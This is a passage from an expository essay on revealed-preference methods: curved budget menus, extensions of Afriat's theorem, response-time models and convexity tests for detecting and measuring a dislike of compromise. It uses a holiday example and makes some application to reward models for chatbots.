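| x² + y² | 10 days in one place | 7.5 days in one place | (5, 5) |
| max(x, y) | 10 days in one place | 7.5 days in one place | 5.95 days in one place |

We learn nothing from the quantity discount, but choices from the other two menus together distinguish the three people. These choices also put bounds on depth. Again, let z days in each place be as good as ten days by the sea. If the seller raises the allowances until each menu offers ten days in one place, the even split is (6.67, 6.67) under the two limits and (8.41, 8.41) under the points. All three people choose as before. So z is at most 6.67 for the person with utility x + y, between 6.67 and 8.41 for the one with x² + y², and at least 8.41 for the one with max(x, y).

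A menu of this kind can also lead a person to choose a bundle in the hidden region. The consumer of Halevy and colleagues, with utility x³y or xy³, never buys the two goods in a ratio between 1 to 3 and 3 to 1 when prices are fixed. From the 1,250-point menu, this consumer would take about (5.53, 4.20) or the reverse, a ratio of 1.3 to 1. At (5.53, 4.20), the menu's edge has the same slope as the indifference curve, so the observer learns that the consumer would give up about 2.3 units of the second good for one more of the first. If the edge bulged more sharply, the consumer would choose a bundle even closer to equal amounts. Samuelson's large buyer, whose own purchases drive up the price, faces a menu like this.

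The direction of the curve matters because it determines whether a mixture of two choices can lie inside both menus. A person with utility max(x, y) takes 5.95 days by the sea when that is slightly cheaper, and about as many days in the mountains when those are slightly cheaper. Halfway between the two holidays is (2.97, 2.97), which lies well inside both menus, so the person has shown that both holidays are better than their mixture, which no convex preference allows. This can't happen if the menus' edges are straight or bow toward the origin, because the bundles outside each menu then form a convex set. One of the two choices must lie outside the other's menu or on its edge, since otherwise each would be strictly revealed preferred to the other. The whole line between the two choices therefore stays out of that menu's interior. This is the idea behind Quah and Tang's result that choices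 from such menus cannot refute convexity. Rosa Matzkin had proved a similar result in 1991 for people with a single best bundle on each menu.

Curved menus are common outside the laboratory. Hausman (1985), in *The Econometrics of Nonlinear Budget Sets*, gives taxes and two-part tariffs as causes. If the tax rate rises with earnings, each extra hour of work brings in less, and the menu of leisure and money bulges outward.

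In *A General Revealed Preference Test for Quasilinear Preferences*, Castillo and Freer (2022) built such menus for 65 students at Texas A&M University. Each student faced 20 menus of ten contracts for typing in data from an 1876 Peruvian census. On one menu, one task paid $5.39 and ten tasks paid $22.42, with each further task adding less pay than the one before. Fifty students chose consistently enough to pass a test for maximising some utility, and 41 of them also passed a test for convex preferences.

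The result depends heavily on how many mistakes the test allows, since students could pass when only about 14 of their 20 choices fitted. The 11 students who picked the same number of tasks every time were the only ones whose choices fitted a utility exactly, and their choices fitted every theory Castillo and Freer tested. The nine who failed the convexity test may have disliked compromises or been careless in a particular way.

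A single curved menu shows only whether z is above or below some value. If the edge bulges too little, everyone with a gap chooses an extreme, and if it bulges too much, nearly everyone chooses the middle. The customer also has to understand a price list on which the fifth day costs 369 times as much as the first.

### From curved menus to a utility function

An analyst still has to find a preference that fits the choices made from such menus. *Afriat's theorem for general budget sets* (Forges and Minelli, 2009) extends Afriat's theorem to menus of almost any shape. The extension mainly requires that a menu be bounded, that anyone who can have a bundle can also have less of it, and that the person choose a bundle on the menu's edge.

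In place of cost, their method uses a number gₜ(b) for each menu t and bundle b. It can be the fraction by which the menu would have to grow for b to lie on its edge. On the 1,250-point menu, g is 0.68 for ten days by the sea, 0 for (5, 5) and −0.2 for (4, 4). As Forges and Minelli prove in the 2006 working paper, some continuous and locally non-satiated utility fits the choices exactly when they contain no cycle of the kind that GARP forbids. It is also equivalent that there are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ with

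uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ gₜ(bₛ)

for every pair of choices bₛ and bₜ. The utility of any bundle b is then the lowest of the values uₜ + λₜ gₜ(b), as in Afriat's construction. For menus that bulge outward, the flat planes of that construction become curved surfaces, and the result need not be concave.

This utility can have a gap that the person's own utility lacks. Suppose the analyst has seen only one choice, in which the person with utility x + y picked (5, 5) from the 1,250-point menu. The construction returns a utility whose indifference curves are copies of the menu's edge, so the gap comes entirely from the menu's shape. Under this utility, 8.41 days in each place are as good as ten days by the sea, while the true figure is 5. To test whether a concave utility would also fit, Forges and Minelli replace each outward-bulging menu with the straight budget that touches it at the chosen bundle, and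 check those budgets for cycles.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) applies the theorem to inverse reinforcement learning. Its main example is a radar that adapts to what it tracks. An observer flies a drone through a series of manoeuvres, each of which changes the limits on what the radar can do, and records the radar's responses. The observer can then use the theorem to test whether the responses maximise some utility and, if they do, to find a set of utilities that fit them.

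The curved limits here arise from the way errors build up in the radar's tracking filter, without anyone designing them. Several limits can also apply at once, as money and travel time did for the holiday-makers. Krishnamurthy notes that the recovered utility need not be concave, but focuses on detecting and predicting the radar's behaviour. That such probes could measure a dislike of compromise is an inference from the theorem.

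Forges and Minelli also prove that choices from enough menus of this general kind identify the whole preference, including the depth of any gap, since the definition of depth uses only which bundles are as good as which. Their proof uses a menu made of two boxes. For example, a customer may have up to six days in each place, or up to ten days by the sea and none in the mountains. Anyone who wants more of both will take either (6, 6) or (10, 0), so the menu amounts to a direct choice between the two. The proof assumes that the observer knows every bundle the person would accept from a menu. Otherwise, someone who is indifferent between the two holidays might take the same one every time and appear to prefer it.

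### Direct pairs

Offering only the two holidays is simpler. The interviewer asks whether the customer would rather have z days in each place or ten days by the sea. At first, the value of z that makes the two equally good could be anywhere from 5 to 10. The interviewer asks about the midpoint of that range, keeps the half that fits the answer, and repeats. The customer with utility x² + y² scores ten days by the sea at 100 and answers as follows.

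| Days offered in each place | Score of the split | Choice | Range left for z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | 112.5 | Split | 5 to 7.5 |
| 6.25 | 78.1 | Sea | 6.25 to 7.5 |
| 6.875 | 94.5 | Sea | 6.88 to 7.5 |
| 7.19 | 103.3 | Split | 6.88 to 7.19 |
| 7.03 | 98.9 | Sea | 7.03 to 7.19 |
| 7.11 | 101.1 | Split | 7.03 to 7.11 |

Six answers cut the range from 5 days to less than 0.1 days and put the depth at 41% or 42%. The person with utility x + y would choose the split every time, which would give a final range of 5 to 5.08 days, and the person with utility max(x, y) would choose the sea every time, which would give 9.92 to 10 days.

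The procedure assumes only that longer holidays are better, so that the answers switch once as z rises, and that the customer makes no mistakes. A single mistake can spoil the result, because halving never returns to a range it has discarded. If the person in the table mistakenly chooses the sea on the first question, every later answer will be for the split, the range will close in on 7.5, and the interviewer will report a depth of at least 50%. If each answer has a 10% chance of being wrong, all six are right only 53% of the time. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer raises this to 84%, but requires 18 answers.

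Customers may also answer strategically. Someone who notices that refusing the split brings a longer split in the next question has a reason to refuse, if they might get one of the holidays. An interviewer can avoid this by fixing the questions in advance and carrying out one randomly chosen answer, as Castillo and Freer did with their 20 menus. But fixed questions are slower than halving.

It takes six answers to locate one point of an indifference curve, where the person values the two stays equally. Locating nine points, for splits from 10% to 90% sea, takes 54 answers. With six goods and ten steps for each ratio, there are about 100,000 kinds of mixture, which would require about 600,000 answers. Nobody will answer that many questions, so whoever asks them has to decide beforehand which compromises matter.

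Enlarging a compromise is also harder when the options are chatbot responses, because a balanced essay is not measured in days, as a holiday is. A developer might instead leave the balanced essay unchanged and remove useful facts one at a time from a one-sided essay until the rater switches to the balanced one. The depth would then be the number of facts removed. This works only if raters agree that more facts are better, which is much less certain than that more holiday is better.

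### Gambles against a sure compromise

Amin and Singh's method of comparing a state with gambles also works for holidays. The customer chooses between the compromise, five days in each place for certain, and a gamble that gives ten days by the sea with probability p and no holiday otherwise. The interviewer varies p to find the value at which the customer is indifferent. Each answer halves the range that could contain this value, so six answers locate it to within 0.016. If the customer maximises expected utility, this value is the utility of the compromise on a scale where no holiday is worth 0 and ten days by the sea are worth 1.

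Suppose the three utility functions also describe how these people take risks. The compromise scores 10 out of 10 for the person with x + y, so that person will accept no risk to avoid it. It scores 50 out of 100 for the person with x² + y² and 5 out of 10 for the person with max(x, y), so both of them answer 0.5.

The gamble therefore fails to separate two people whose gaps are 41% and 100% deep, because the person with x² + y² gains more from the tenth day by the sea than from the first, and so likes to gamble on long holidays. Someone with utility √(x² + y²) would make all the same choices as that person when nothing is uncertain, but would answer 0.71. We can separate the first two people by also asking how many certain days by the sea are as good as an even chance of ten. The person with x² + y² says 7.07 and the one with max(x, y) says 5, which are also the numbers of sea days each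 finds as good as the compromise. A direct pair would have revealed this in one step.

Expected utility adds information that no choice between sure holidays can reveal. For example, an answer of 0.5 means that the customer would rather run a 40% risk of having no holiday than take the compromise. A travel agent who is unsure whether the sea hotel has a free room needs to know this. As with purchases, the added information is wrong if the person does not follow the theory.

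People often don't maximise expected utility. In an experiment Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, 80% of 95 people preferred a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000. When the experimenters divided both probabilities by four, 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. Someone who maximises expected utility would not switch, because the division doesn't change which option has the higher expected utility. Many people seem to give extra weight to certainty, and the compromise is the only certain option in the holiday question, so it will look better than it is.

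Other people have the opposite tendency. Halevy and colleagues' elation seeker follows Faruk Gul's 1991 theory and gives a chance p of the better outcome the weight p / (0.25 + 0.75p), so an even chance counts as 80%. If this person values the compromise at 0.5, they will be indifferent between it and the gamble when p is only 0.2. An analyst who assumes expected utility will then report that the compromise is worth 0.2, less than half its real value.

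An interviewer can check for both tendencies by asking the question again with every probability cut to a quarter. A customer who follows expected utility will be indifferent at the same p, so a different answer shows that p is not a reliable measure of depth.

Researchers disagree about how often people violate expected utility, because people also answer inconsistently. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer address this problem in *Time Will Tell* (2021), and their 2018 working paper describes a study by Buschena and Zilberman (2000). In that study, other theories explained the data better than expected utility did if the size of people's errors was assumed to be the same for every pair of gambles, but none explained the same data better if the size could vary from pair to pair.

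### Mistakes as a measure of depth

Under the logit choice rule, the difference in value between two options is the logarithm of the odds of choosing one over the other. Someone who chooses ten days by the sea over the compromise in 90% of trials values the ten days log(90/10) = 2.2 higher, and someone who does so in 99% of trials values them 4.6 higher. These differences are in units of the noise in that person's choices. To express the gap in days, the interviewer has to ask about other holidays too, or look for the even split that the person chooses half the time.

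The estimate becomes less precise as the gap gets deeper. After 100 trials, the standard error is about 0.3 if the person chooses the sea 90% of the time and about 1.0 if they choose it 99% of the time. If all 100 answers favour the sea, there is no finite estimate, but the interviewer can say with 95% confidence that the person would choose the compromise at most 3% of the time, so the difference is at least 3.5. A thousand unanimous answers raise the lower limit to 5.8. There is still no upper limit, which is Hotelling's problem. If the true difference is 10, the person will choose the compromise about once in 22,000 trials.

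One way round this is to measure the gap in several steps. Suppose the interviewer finds three holidays that divide the gap in value between the compromise and ten days by the sea into four steps of 2.5. The person will choose the better of two neighbouring holidays 92% of the time, so a hundred trials on each step would put the total at 10 with a standard error of about 0.75. The steps must avoid pairs in which one holiday plainly contains the other. People hardly ever choose nine days by the sea over ten, for example, however close the two are in value. Alternating between sea and mountain holidays avoids such pairs.

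All these figures depend on the shape of the logit rule, especially for deep gaps. If a person chooses the sea 99.9% of the time, the logit rule implies a difference of 6.9. If the errors follow a normal distribution, scaled so that choosing it 90% of the time still implies a difference of 2.2, the difference is 5.3.

Inattention is a bigger problem. A rater who clicks at random in 2% of trials will choose the compromise by accident in 1% of them, however bad it is. The analyst will then report a difference of about 4.6 for every very deep gap, with a reasonably small standard error.

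The variation may be deliberate. Quah and Tang cite experiments by Agranov and Ortoleva, among others, which suggest that people sometimes vary their answers because they like to randomise. A customer who picks the mountains three times out of ten may want a 30% chance of the mountains, in which case the odds do not measure a difference in value.

### Response times

People decide faster when one option is much better than the other. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues trace the evidence back to a 1937 study of favourite colours, and more recent studies found the same pattern in choices about risk and about waiting for money. Response times can therefore show something about depth even when the answers are unanimous.

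Psychologists usually describe this with the drift-diffusion model. While a person considers two options, evidence builds up along a random path that drifts towards the better option, and the person answers when the path reaches one of two boundaries. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) sets out the model with a drift of v, the difference in value, and boundaries at b and −b. The probability of choosing the better option is then σ(2bv), where σ is the function in the Bradley-Terry model, so the model gives the logit rule if one ignores decision times. A standard formula for the mean decision time is (b/v) tanh(bv), where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1. The table applies both formulas.

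| Difference in value, on the logit scale | How often the person picks the compromise | Mean decision time, compared with a choice between equals |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 1 time in 10 | 73% |
| 4.6 | 1 time in 100 | 43% |
| 10 | 1 time in 22,000 | 20% |
| 20 | 1 time in 485 million | 10% |

No practical number of answers would distinguish the last two rows, but decisions take half as long in one as in the other. If the model is right, we can use decision times to measure a gap for which the answers alone would give only a lower limit.

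However, measured response times also include the time people take to read and to press the button. Someone comparing two long chatbot responses may spend a minute reading and a second deciding, and the difference between the last two rows would then be a tenth of a second. Extended versions of the model include a separate reading time, which helps if that time is roughly constant. This seems more likely for pictures of hotels than for essays.

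Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use response times without relying on the drift-diffusion model. They first show why answers alone are not enough. Suppose a person feels the sea is better than the compromise by 1 on 80 occasions out of 100, and worse by 6 on the other 20. This person chooses the sea 80% of the time, though the compromise is better by 0.4 on average, so an analyst who assumes that errors are symmetric will get the ranking wrong.

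Response times can reveal the problem because people answer faster when they feel strongly. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues prove that the sea must be at least as good as the compromise on average if, for every time limit, the person chose the sea at least as often as the compromise within that limit. They assume only that larger differences in value bring faster answers, so the result holds however the errors are distributed. Here the 20 choices of the compromise will be among the fastest answers, which puts the compromise ahead at short time limits. The condition therefore fails, and the test correctly gives no conclusion.

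If errors are symmetric, response times can also rank two compromises that nobody has compared directly. Suppose a customer chooses ten days by the sea over (5, 5) in 80% of trials and over (7, 3) in 75%. For each pair, the analyst divides the share of choices against the sea by the share for it, which gives 25% and 33%. The analyst then finds the time within which the customer made the fastest 25% of the choices for the sea in the first pair, and the fastest 33% in the second. If these times are 2 and 3 seconds, the choice between the sea and (7, 3) was closer, so (7, 3) is the better compromise. The published article reports remarkable accuracy in predicting choices outside the data, though predicting choices accurately is not quite the same as measuring the depth of a gap.

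Response times may also help with pooled ratings. In an earlier example, 60% of raters valued the compromise 1 unit more than an extreme and 40% valued it 10 units less, so on average they valued it 3.4 units less. If these raters err as the logit rule describes, the compromise wins 44% of its comparisons, and a pooled reward model scores it only about 0.25 units below the extreme. Echenique and colleagues give quick answers a large weight and slow ones almost none, so the fast rejections by the 40% count for more. They prove that the weighted average approaches the true average as the number of raters grows, even if raters are anonymous and each answers only once.

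In their tests on simulated data and on real choices between sooner and later payments, the method did as well as one given the boundary b in advance. A method that used only the answers stopped improving at a fixed error. They assume all raters share the same boundary, so a hasty rater will look like one with strong feelings.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a model that sees only a few binary answers cannot adapt to every new kind of rater. Adding response times removes this obstacle. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) notes that these times cost almost nothing to collect and reduce the number of comparisons a developer needs. But according to Echenique and colleagues, the standard data sets for training chatbots do not include them.

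### When the account of mistakes is wrong

Every method that uses mistakes needs a definition of a mistake, and behaviour alone cannot provide one. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved a general version of this in 2018. They split a person's behaviour into a reward and a planner, the procedure that turns the reward into actions. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward. A customer who never takes a split holiday may dislike split holidays and choose well, or love them and make the same mistake every time.

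Armstrong and Mindermann showed that a preference for simple explanations doesn't settle the matter, so we can't reject the second explanation just because it is more complicated. Some absurd explanations are about as simple as any can be. One is that the person has no preferences and merely behaves as they do, and another is that the person pursues the exact opposite of what they want. The sensible explanation, which includes particular wishes and particular human failings, may well be more complicated. An analyst therefore needs an outside assumption, such as that people usually choose what they prefer when they have time to think and nothing distracts them.

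In 2022, Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan showed that very small errors in the model of human behaviour can make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong if they fall in the worst places. They also found conditions under which the error in the reward grows only in proportion to the error in the model.

Questions about compromises are least useful for measuring depth when the person almost always gives the same answer. Nearly all the evidence about depth is then the difference between 1 mistake in 100 and 1 in 22,000, which a little inattention hides. An interviewer can instead enlarge the compromise until the person chooses it about half the time. Any model with symmetric errors implies that the two options are then equally good, and a 2% rate of random clicks doesn't change an even split.

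## Test whether the answers rule out convex preferences

Suppose a customer of the booking site prefers ten days by the sea to five days there and five in the mountains, and also prefers ten days in the mountains to that split. These two answers rule out every convex preference, which no number of purchases at fixed prices could do. The split holiday is a mixture of the other two, so a convex preference would make it at least as good as the worse of them, but this customer finds it worse than both.

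Both answers must come from the same person, since a sea lover and a mountain lover could supply one each. The customer must also strictly prefer the ten days to the split. Someone with utility x + y finds all three holidays equally good and may happen to pick the ten days both times. An interviewer can guard against such ties by offering a slightly longer split, say 5.5 days in each place, which the person with utility x + y will take. If longer holidays are better, anyone who still refuses must find (5, 5) worse than the ten days.

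Suppose a customer clearly prefers ten days by the sea to ten in the mountains, but chooses ten in the mountains over five of each. If the second choice was a tie, a convex preference can fit both answers, but only a strange one. The midpoint between 9.99 days by the sea and ten in the mountains is (4.995, 5), which is worse than (5, 5) and therefore worse than ten days in the mountains. Convexity then makes 9.99 days by the sea worse than ten in the mountains, although ten days by the sea are better. Quah and Tang give a similar example with choices from curved menus, which fit a convex preference but no continuous one. An analyst who assumes that a few minutes more or less by the sea make little difference can reject convexity in such cases too.

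### The separating property

Answers that together rule out convex preferences are harder to spot when they concern different compromises. Suppose a customer compares ten-day holidays that differ only in the number of days by the sea, and prefers 10 sea days to 6, and 2 sea days to 7. Both 6 and 7 lie between 2 and 10, so if the customer's preferences were convex, each would be at least as good as the worse of 2 and 10. If 10 were the worse, or the two tied, 6 would be at least as good as 10, which contradicts the first answer. If 2 were the worse, 7 would be at least as good as 2, which contradicts the second.

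Quah and Tang turn this reasoning into a general test. Any finite group of options has a worst member, possibly tied with others. If the person's preferences are convex, every mixture of the group is at least as good as that worst member. So is anything the person has revealed to be at least as good as one of these mixtures, and so are all further mixtures made with it. Adding these options repeatedly until there is nothing left to add gives an enlarged group. The worst member of the original group can't be strictly better than anything in the enlarged group.

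A group has the separating property if at least one member could be the worst in this sense, meaning the person has not revealed it to be strictly better than anything in the enlarged group. Quah and Tang prove that some convex preference fits the answers if and only if every finite group has this property. We only need to check groups in which the person has strictly preferred each option to something.

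That can still be a great many groups. With 40 such options there are about a trillion. Quah and Tang therefore give an elimination algorithm:

1. Start with all the options that the person has strictly preferred to something.
2. Work out the enlarged group.
3. Remove every option that the person has not strictly preferred to anything in the enlarged group.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the options that remain.

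If no options remain, a convex preference fits. If options remain but a round removes none of them, no convex preference fits. The number of checks is at most the number of options at the start.

### The algorithm by hand

Another customer choosing among ten-day holidays prefers 6 sea days to 3, 9 to 4, and 3 to 1. The starting options are 3, 6 and 9. All the answers are strict preferences, so the enlarged group contains only mixtures of these options, which are all the numbers of sea days from 3 to 9.

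| Round | Options left | Enlarged group | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 6, 9 | 3 to 9 | 3, because it beat only 1, which is outside |
| 2 | 6, 9 | 6 to 9 | 6 and 9, because they beat only 3 and 4, which are outside |

Nothing is left after two rounds, so the answers fit a convex preference. The rounds also give an example of one, which ranks holidays with 6 to 9 sea days first, those with at least 3 but fewer than 6 next, and all others last.

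The interviewer now asks whether the customer prefers 3 sea days or 5, and the customer says 3. The starting options are still 3, 6 and 9, and the enlarged group still runs from 3 to 9. But the customer has now chosen 3 over 5, 6 over 3, and 9 over 4, and the rejected options 5, 3 and 4 are all in the enlarged group. The first round therefore removes nothing, so no convex preference fits the four answers.

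The question about 3 and 5 could rule out convex preferences. The customer prefers 6 to 3, and 5 lies between them, so any convex preference that fits the earlier answers makes 5 at least as good as 3. Quah and Tang prove that one can find all such predictions by adding the opposite answer to the record and checking whether the test fails. An interviewer can therefore try out hypothetical answers before asking the customer more questions. A question about 6 and 9, for example, could not have ruled out convex preferences, because the record would have passed whichever the customer chose.

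An answer counts even if it may reflect a tie. Suppose someone strictly prefers both 4 and 6 sea days to 9, and chose 10 over 5, though the two may have seemed equally good. The mixtures of 4 and 6 include 5, so 10 joins the enlarged group, which then runs from 4 to 10 and includes 9. Since the person strictly prefers 4 and 6 to 9, these answers rule out convex preferences.

With more goods, it may take more answers to rule out convex preferences. Suppose city breaks are added as a third option, and a customer prefers nine days in any single place to three days in each. Any two of these answers fit a convex preference, because no mixture of two single-place holidays includes days in the third place. All three answers together rule it out, because the even split is an equal mixture of the three single-place holidays. With six kinds of place, it can take six answers. An interviewer who looks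 only for contradictory pairs will miss these cases.

The analyst can also assume that more of every good is better. Suppose a customer prefers eight days by the sea to (5, 5), and eight in the mountains to (5, 5). The answers pass the basic test because the customer was never asked about the halfway mixture, (4, 4). But if more is better, (4, 4) is worse than (5, 5) and so worse than both eight-day holidays, and the answers fail. An assumption like this covers infinitely many pairs of options. Quah and Tang show that a finite number of checks is still enough if, whenever the assumption ranks one option above another, it keeps that ranking after the analyst mixes both with the same third option in the same proportions.

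For options on a single scale, the algorithm uses only their order, because the test depends only on which options lie between which others. This should make it usable on chatbot responses, even though there is no natural unit for measuring how balanced a response is. A developer who can order several responses from strongly in favour of a proposal, through balanced, to strongly against could run the test on one rater's comparisons.

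### Mixtures of lotteries

Most experiments on whether people like or dislike mixtures use gambles. A mixture of two lotteries is a new lottery in which chance decides which of the two the person plays, not a compromise between their prizes. If the holiday-maker with utility x² + y² maximises expected utility, a coin toss between ten days by the sea and ten in the mountains is exactly as good as either. This person's preferences are convex over lotteries but not over holidays, where an even split would have to be 41% longer to be as good as ten days in one place. We therefore can't use experiments on mixtures of lotteries to learn how many people dislike split holidays.

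Quah and Tang applied their test to an experiment that Carlos Alós-Ferrer and colleagues published in 2026. Each of 103 people saw 37 pairs of lotteries, and each lottery had four equally likely money prizes. For every pair, a person could choose either lottery or a mixture of the two that gave the first lottery a chance of a quarter, a half or three quarters.

The analysis required preferences to respect one of two dominance conditions. One lottery first-order stochastically dominates another if its chance of reaching every amount of money is at least as high, and for some amount is higher. Almost everyone should prefer the dominant lottery. One lottery second-order dominates another if its average shortfall from every target amount is no larger, and for some target is smaller. Getting 20 for certain second-order dominates an even chance of 10 or 30, though neither first-order dominates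 the other. Someone whose preferences respect second-order dominance is averse to risk.

Quah and Tang allowed for mistakes by deleting up to four of each person's choices. The table gives the number of people, out of 103, whose remaining choices fitted.

| Most choices deleted | First-order dominance, with or without convexity | Second-order dominance, any preference | Second-order dominance, convex preference |
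|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 19 |
| 1 | 103 | 46 | 34 |
| 2 | 103 | 72 | 57 |
| 3 | 103 | 82 | 74 |
| 4 | 103 | 92 | 80 |

When the test assumed first-order dominance, requiring convexity ruled out nobody. This is weak evidence that people's preferences over lotteries are convex, because the answers were unlikely to fail the test. Quah and Tang treat a chosen mixture as at least as good as the alternatives, not strictly better, so all the strict preferences come from the dominance condition. Without that condition, any answers would be consistent with indifference between all lotteries. First-order dominance ranks fewer pairs of lotteries than second-order dominance, so contradictions are less likely to appear.

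Under second-order dominance with one choice deleted, the choices of 46 people fitted some preference, but only 34 of them fitted a convex one. Quah and Tang associate convexity with caution and suggest that caution and risk aversion may be separate traits. The 12 people who fitted only a non-convex preference do not necessarily dislike mixtures. Convexity adds a restriction, so people who make careless mistakes are also more likely to fail the convexity test.

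Feldman and Rehbeck (2022), in *Revealing a preference for mixtures*, gave people more chances to mix. They asked 144 students at the University of California, San Diego to set a slider between two lotteries 79 times. The prizes were $2, $10 and $30, so one end of the slider might be a certain $10 and the other a gamble on $2 or $30. Under expected utility, a mixture's value is the weighted average of the two lotteries' values, so one end of the slider is always best unless the lotteries are equally good. But 136 students chose a mixture at least once, mixtures made up 44.6% of all choices, and only one student's choices fitted expected utility.

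The slider started in the middle, so some students might have left it near there. To check, Feldman and Rehbeck simulated people who always stopped close to the middle and others who set the slider at random. For each student and simulated person, they measured how many choices a single preference could explain. All 144 students did better on this measure than 95% of the simulated people who stayed near the middle, and 141 did better than 95% of those who chose at random. But only 14 students made choices that a single preference could fully explain.

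Many people therefore like mixtures of lotteries, at least on some menus. The experiment can't show how many dislike them on others, because its menus were straight lines across the space of possible lotteries, and Hotelling's limit applies to these lines just as it does to budgets. Someone who disliked mixtures would always choose an end of the slider, but so would someone who maximises expected utility. By Quah and Tang's result on such menus, if a student's choices fitted some preference, they also fitted a convex one.

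### Compromises between amounts of money

A closer parallel to the split holiday is a portfolio that pays one amount if a fair coin lands heads and another if it lands tails. Mixing (30, 10) and (10, 30) equally gives (20, 20), a certain payment of 20. Anyone who cares only about the amounts and their chances finds the two risky portfolios equally good. A single answer can then rule out convexity. If the person prefers (30, 10) to a certain 20, they must also prefer (10, 30) to it, so the mixture is worse than both portfolios. Quah and Tang show that an analyst can build this symmetry into the test by adding the mirror image of every recorded choice.

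Halevy, Persitz and Zrill (2016), in *Parametric Recoverability of Preferences*, asked questions of this kind. The 203 people they recruited at the University of British Columbia first chose portfolios from 22 straight budgets each. A computer immediately fitted Gul's formula, the one behind the "elation seeking" investor, to each person's choices in two ways. One method minimised the distance between the predicted and chosen portfolios, and the other minimised the money the person would have wasted if the fitted utility were their true one. Each person then chose between a risky portfolio and a certain payment in nine pairs, selected so that the two fitted utilities predicted opposite answers.

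At least one of the methods found a non-convex preference for 53 people (26%), and both did for 29 (14%). These figures are probably the closest thing to an estimate of how common a dislike of compromise is in this setting, but they count fitted curves, not people whose answers ruled out convexity. The curves were fitted to choices from straight budgets, and 92 of the 203 people satisfied GARP, so by Afriat's theorem a concave utility would also fit all of those 92 people's choices. Any gaps in the fitted curves come from the formula used to fit them.

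Halevy and colleagues show how uncertain the depth of such a gap is. They simulated two people who make identical purchases on straight budgets but have different preferences in the hidden region. Both make sure of 10 tokens and bet the rest on the cheaper asset, unless prices are extreme. For purchases like these, the method based on wasted money gives the larger amount a weight of 57%, and the method based on distance gives it 92%. The two fits also differ in how quickly extra money loses its value. Under the first fit, an even chance of 30 or 10 is worth as much as a certain 20.3, so the gap is less than 2% deep. Under the second, the same chance is worth 26.6, so the gap is 33% deep.

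The direct questions helped to choose between the fits. Among the 29 people for whom both methods found a gap, the method based on wasted money correctly predicted 62.5% of 261 answers, compared with 50% for guessing. For 21 of these people, the method based on distance found the stronger taste for extremes. Analysts who rely on purchases alone may therefore exaggerate a gap as well as miss one, though Halevy and colleagues do not conclude that the distance method always exaggerates.

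A further difficulty is that the menu may change what an option means to people. In the dictator game, one person decides how much money to give to a stranger. John List reported in 2007 that fewer people gave anything when they could also take money from the stranger. The options can be placed on a line, with taking at one end, doing nothing in the middle, and giving at the other end. Someone who switches from giving to taking seems to prefer both to doing nothing, which no convex preference allows. But someone who switches from giving to doing nothing, although giving is still possible, has no fixed preference over these options. A likely explanation is that doing nothing feels less selfish when taking is possible. The options may also have changed in meaning for those who switched to taking, so their choices don't prove that their preferences are not convex.

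### Mistakes and weak tests

A person can fail a convexity test without disliking compromises. Suppose a customer likes the sea best, the split holiday next and the mountains least, and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. This customer will choose both extremes over the split 9% of the time (0.9 × 0.1). Someone who likes the split least will do so 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9).

If only a few people dislike compromises, most of those who fail the test may have convex preferences. If 50 of 1,000 customers dislike the split and the other 950 have the convex ranking just described, on average about 41 of the 50 will fail, but so will about 86 of the 950. Only about a third of the customers who fail will have a gap. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer raises that share to about two thirds. Mistaken answers could also explain why some of the nine students failed Castillo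 and Freer's convexity test.

Repetition also allows a proper statistical test. The researcher asks the customer to choose between the sea and the split 20 times, and between the mountains and the split 20 times, with other questions in between, and rejects convexity only if the customer chooses the extreme at least 15 times in both sets. A customer with convex preferences finds at least one of the extremes no better than the split. If people pick the option they like less at most half the time, the chance that this customer chooses that extreme 15 or more times is at most 2.1%, and so is the chance of wrongly rejecting convexity. If a customer prefers both extremes to the split and errs 10% of the time, the test has a 98% chance of correctly rejecting convexity. The calculation assumes that the answers are independent, which they won't be if customers remember and repeat their earlier ones.

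Some variation in answers may also be deliberate. Feldman and Rehbeck offered two of their pairs of lotteries three more times each, without the option to mix. Students who had given one lottery more weight when they could mix also tended to pick it more often in the repeated choices, with correlations of 0.42 and 0.33. An interviewer can check for this by offering the customer a coin toss between the two holidays. If the customer takes it, their changing answers may reflect a wish for variety in the outcome rather than carelessness.

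Long questionnaires make exact tests too strict. Someone who makes a mistake in 2% of choices has only a 47% chance of answering 37 questions without one. Quah and Tang therefore delete some choices, but deletion can also hide preferences that really aren't convex. If a customer gives the two answers that rule out convexity and 35 others that have nothing to do with it, deleting either of the two lets the customer pass. An analyst who allows for mistakes this way should ask several separate questions about the same compromise, so that one deletion can't remove all the evidence.

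Someone who clicks at random chooses both extremes over the split only a quarter of the time, so 75% of random clickers would pass the two-question test. Passing a test with so few questions is very weak evidence of convexity.

### Tastes that change between questions

Even careful answers can mislead if the customer's tastes change between questions. In summer, a customer ranks the sea first, the split second and the mountains last, and in winter she reverses the order. Each ranking is compatible with convex preferences. But if the interviewer asks her to choose between the sea and the split in summer, and between the mountains and the split in winter, she chooses an extreme both times and seems to dislike compromise.

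Asking the questions in the wrong season can hide a gap in the same way. In summer, someone who dislikes splitting holidays may still choose a split over ten days in the mountains, and in winter they may choose it over ten days by the sea. Together, these answers fit a convex preference that ranks the split first.

*Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data* (Liang 2016) studies how to distinguish mistakes from multiple preferences. It treats inconsistent choices as imperfect attempts to follow a small number of preferences, and shows that an analyst can recover that number by keeping both the number of preferences and the number of unexplained choices low. With only the two seasonal answers, this approach would pick the wrong explanation, because a single non-convex preference explains both. The interviewer also needs to ask the customer to choose between the sea and the mountains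 in each season. If that choice changes with the season, no single preference fits, but two convex ones do. It is simpler still to ask about all three pairs on the same day, when the customer's tastes are likely to be the same.

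## Choose a reward model that can represent the gap

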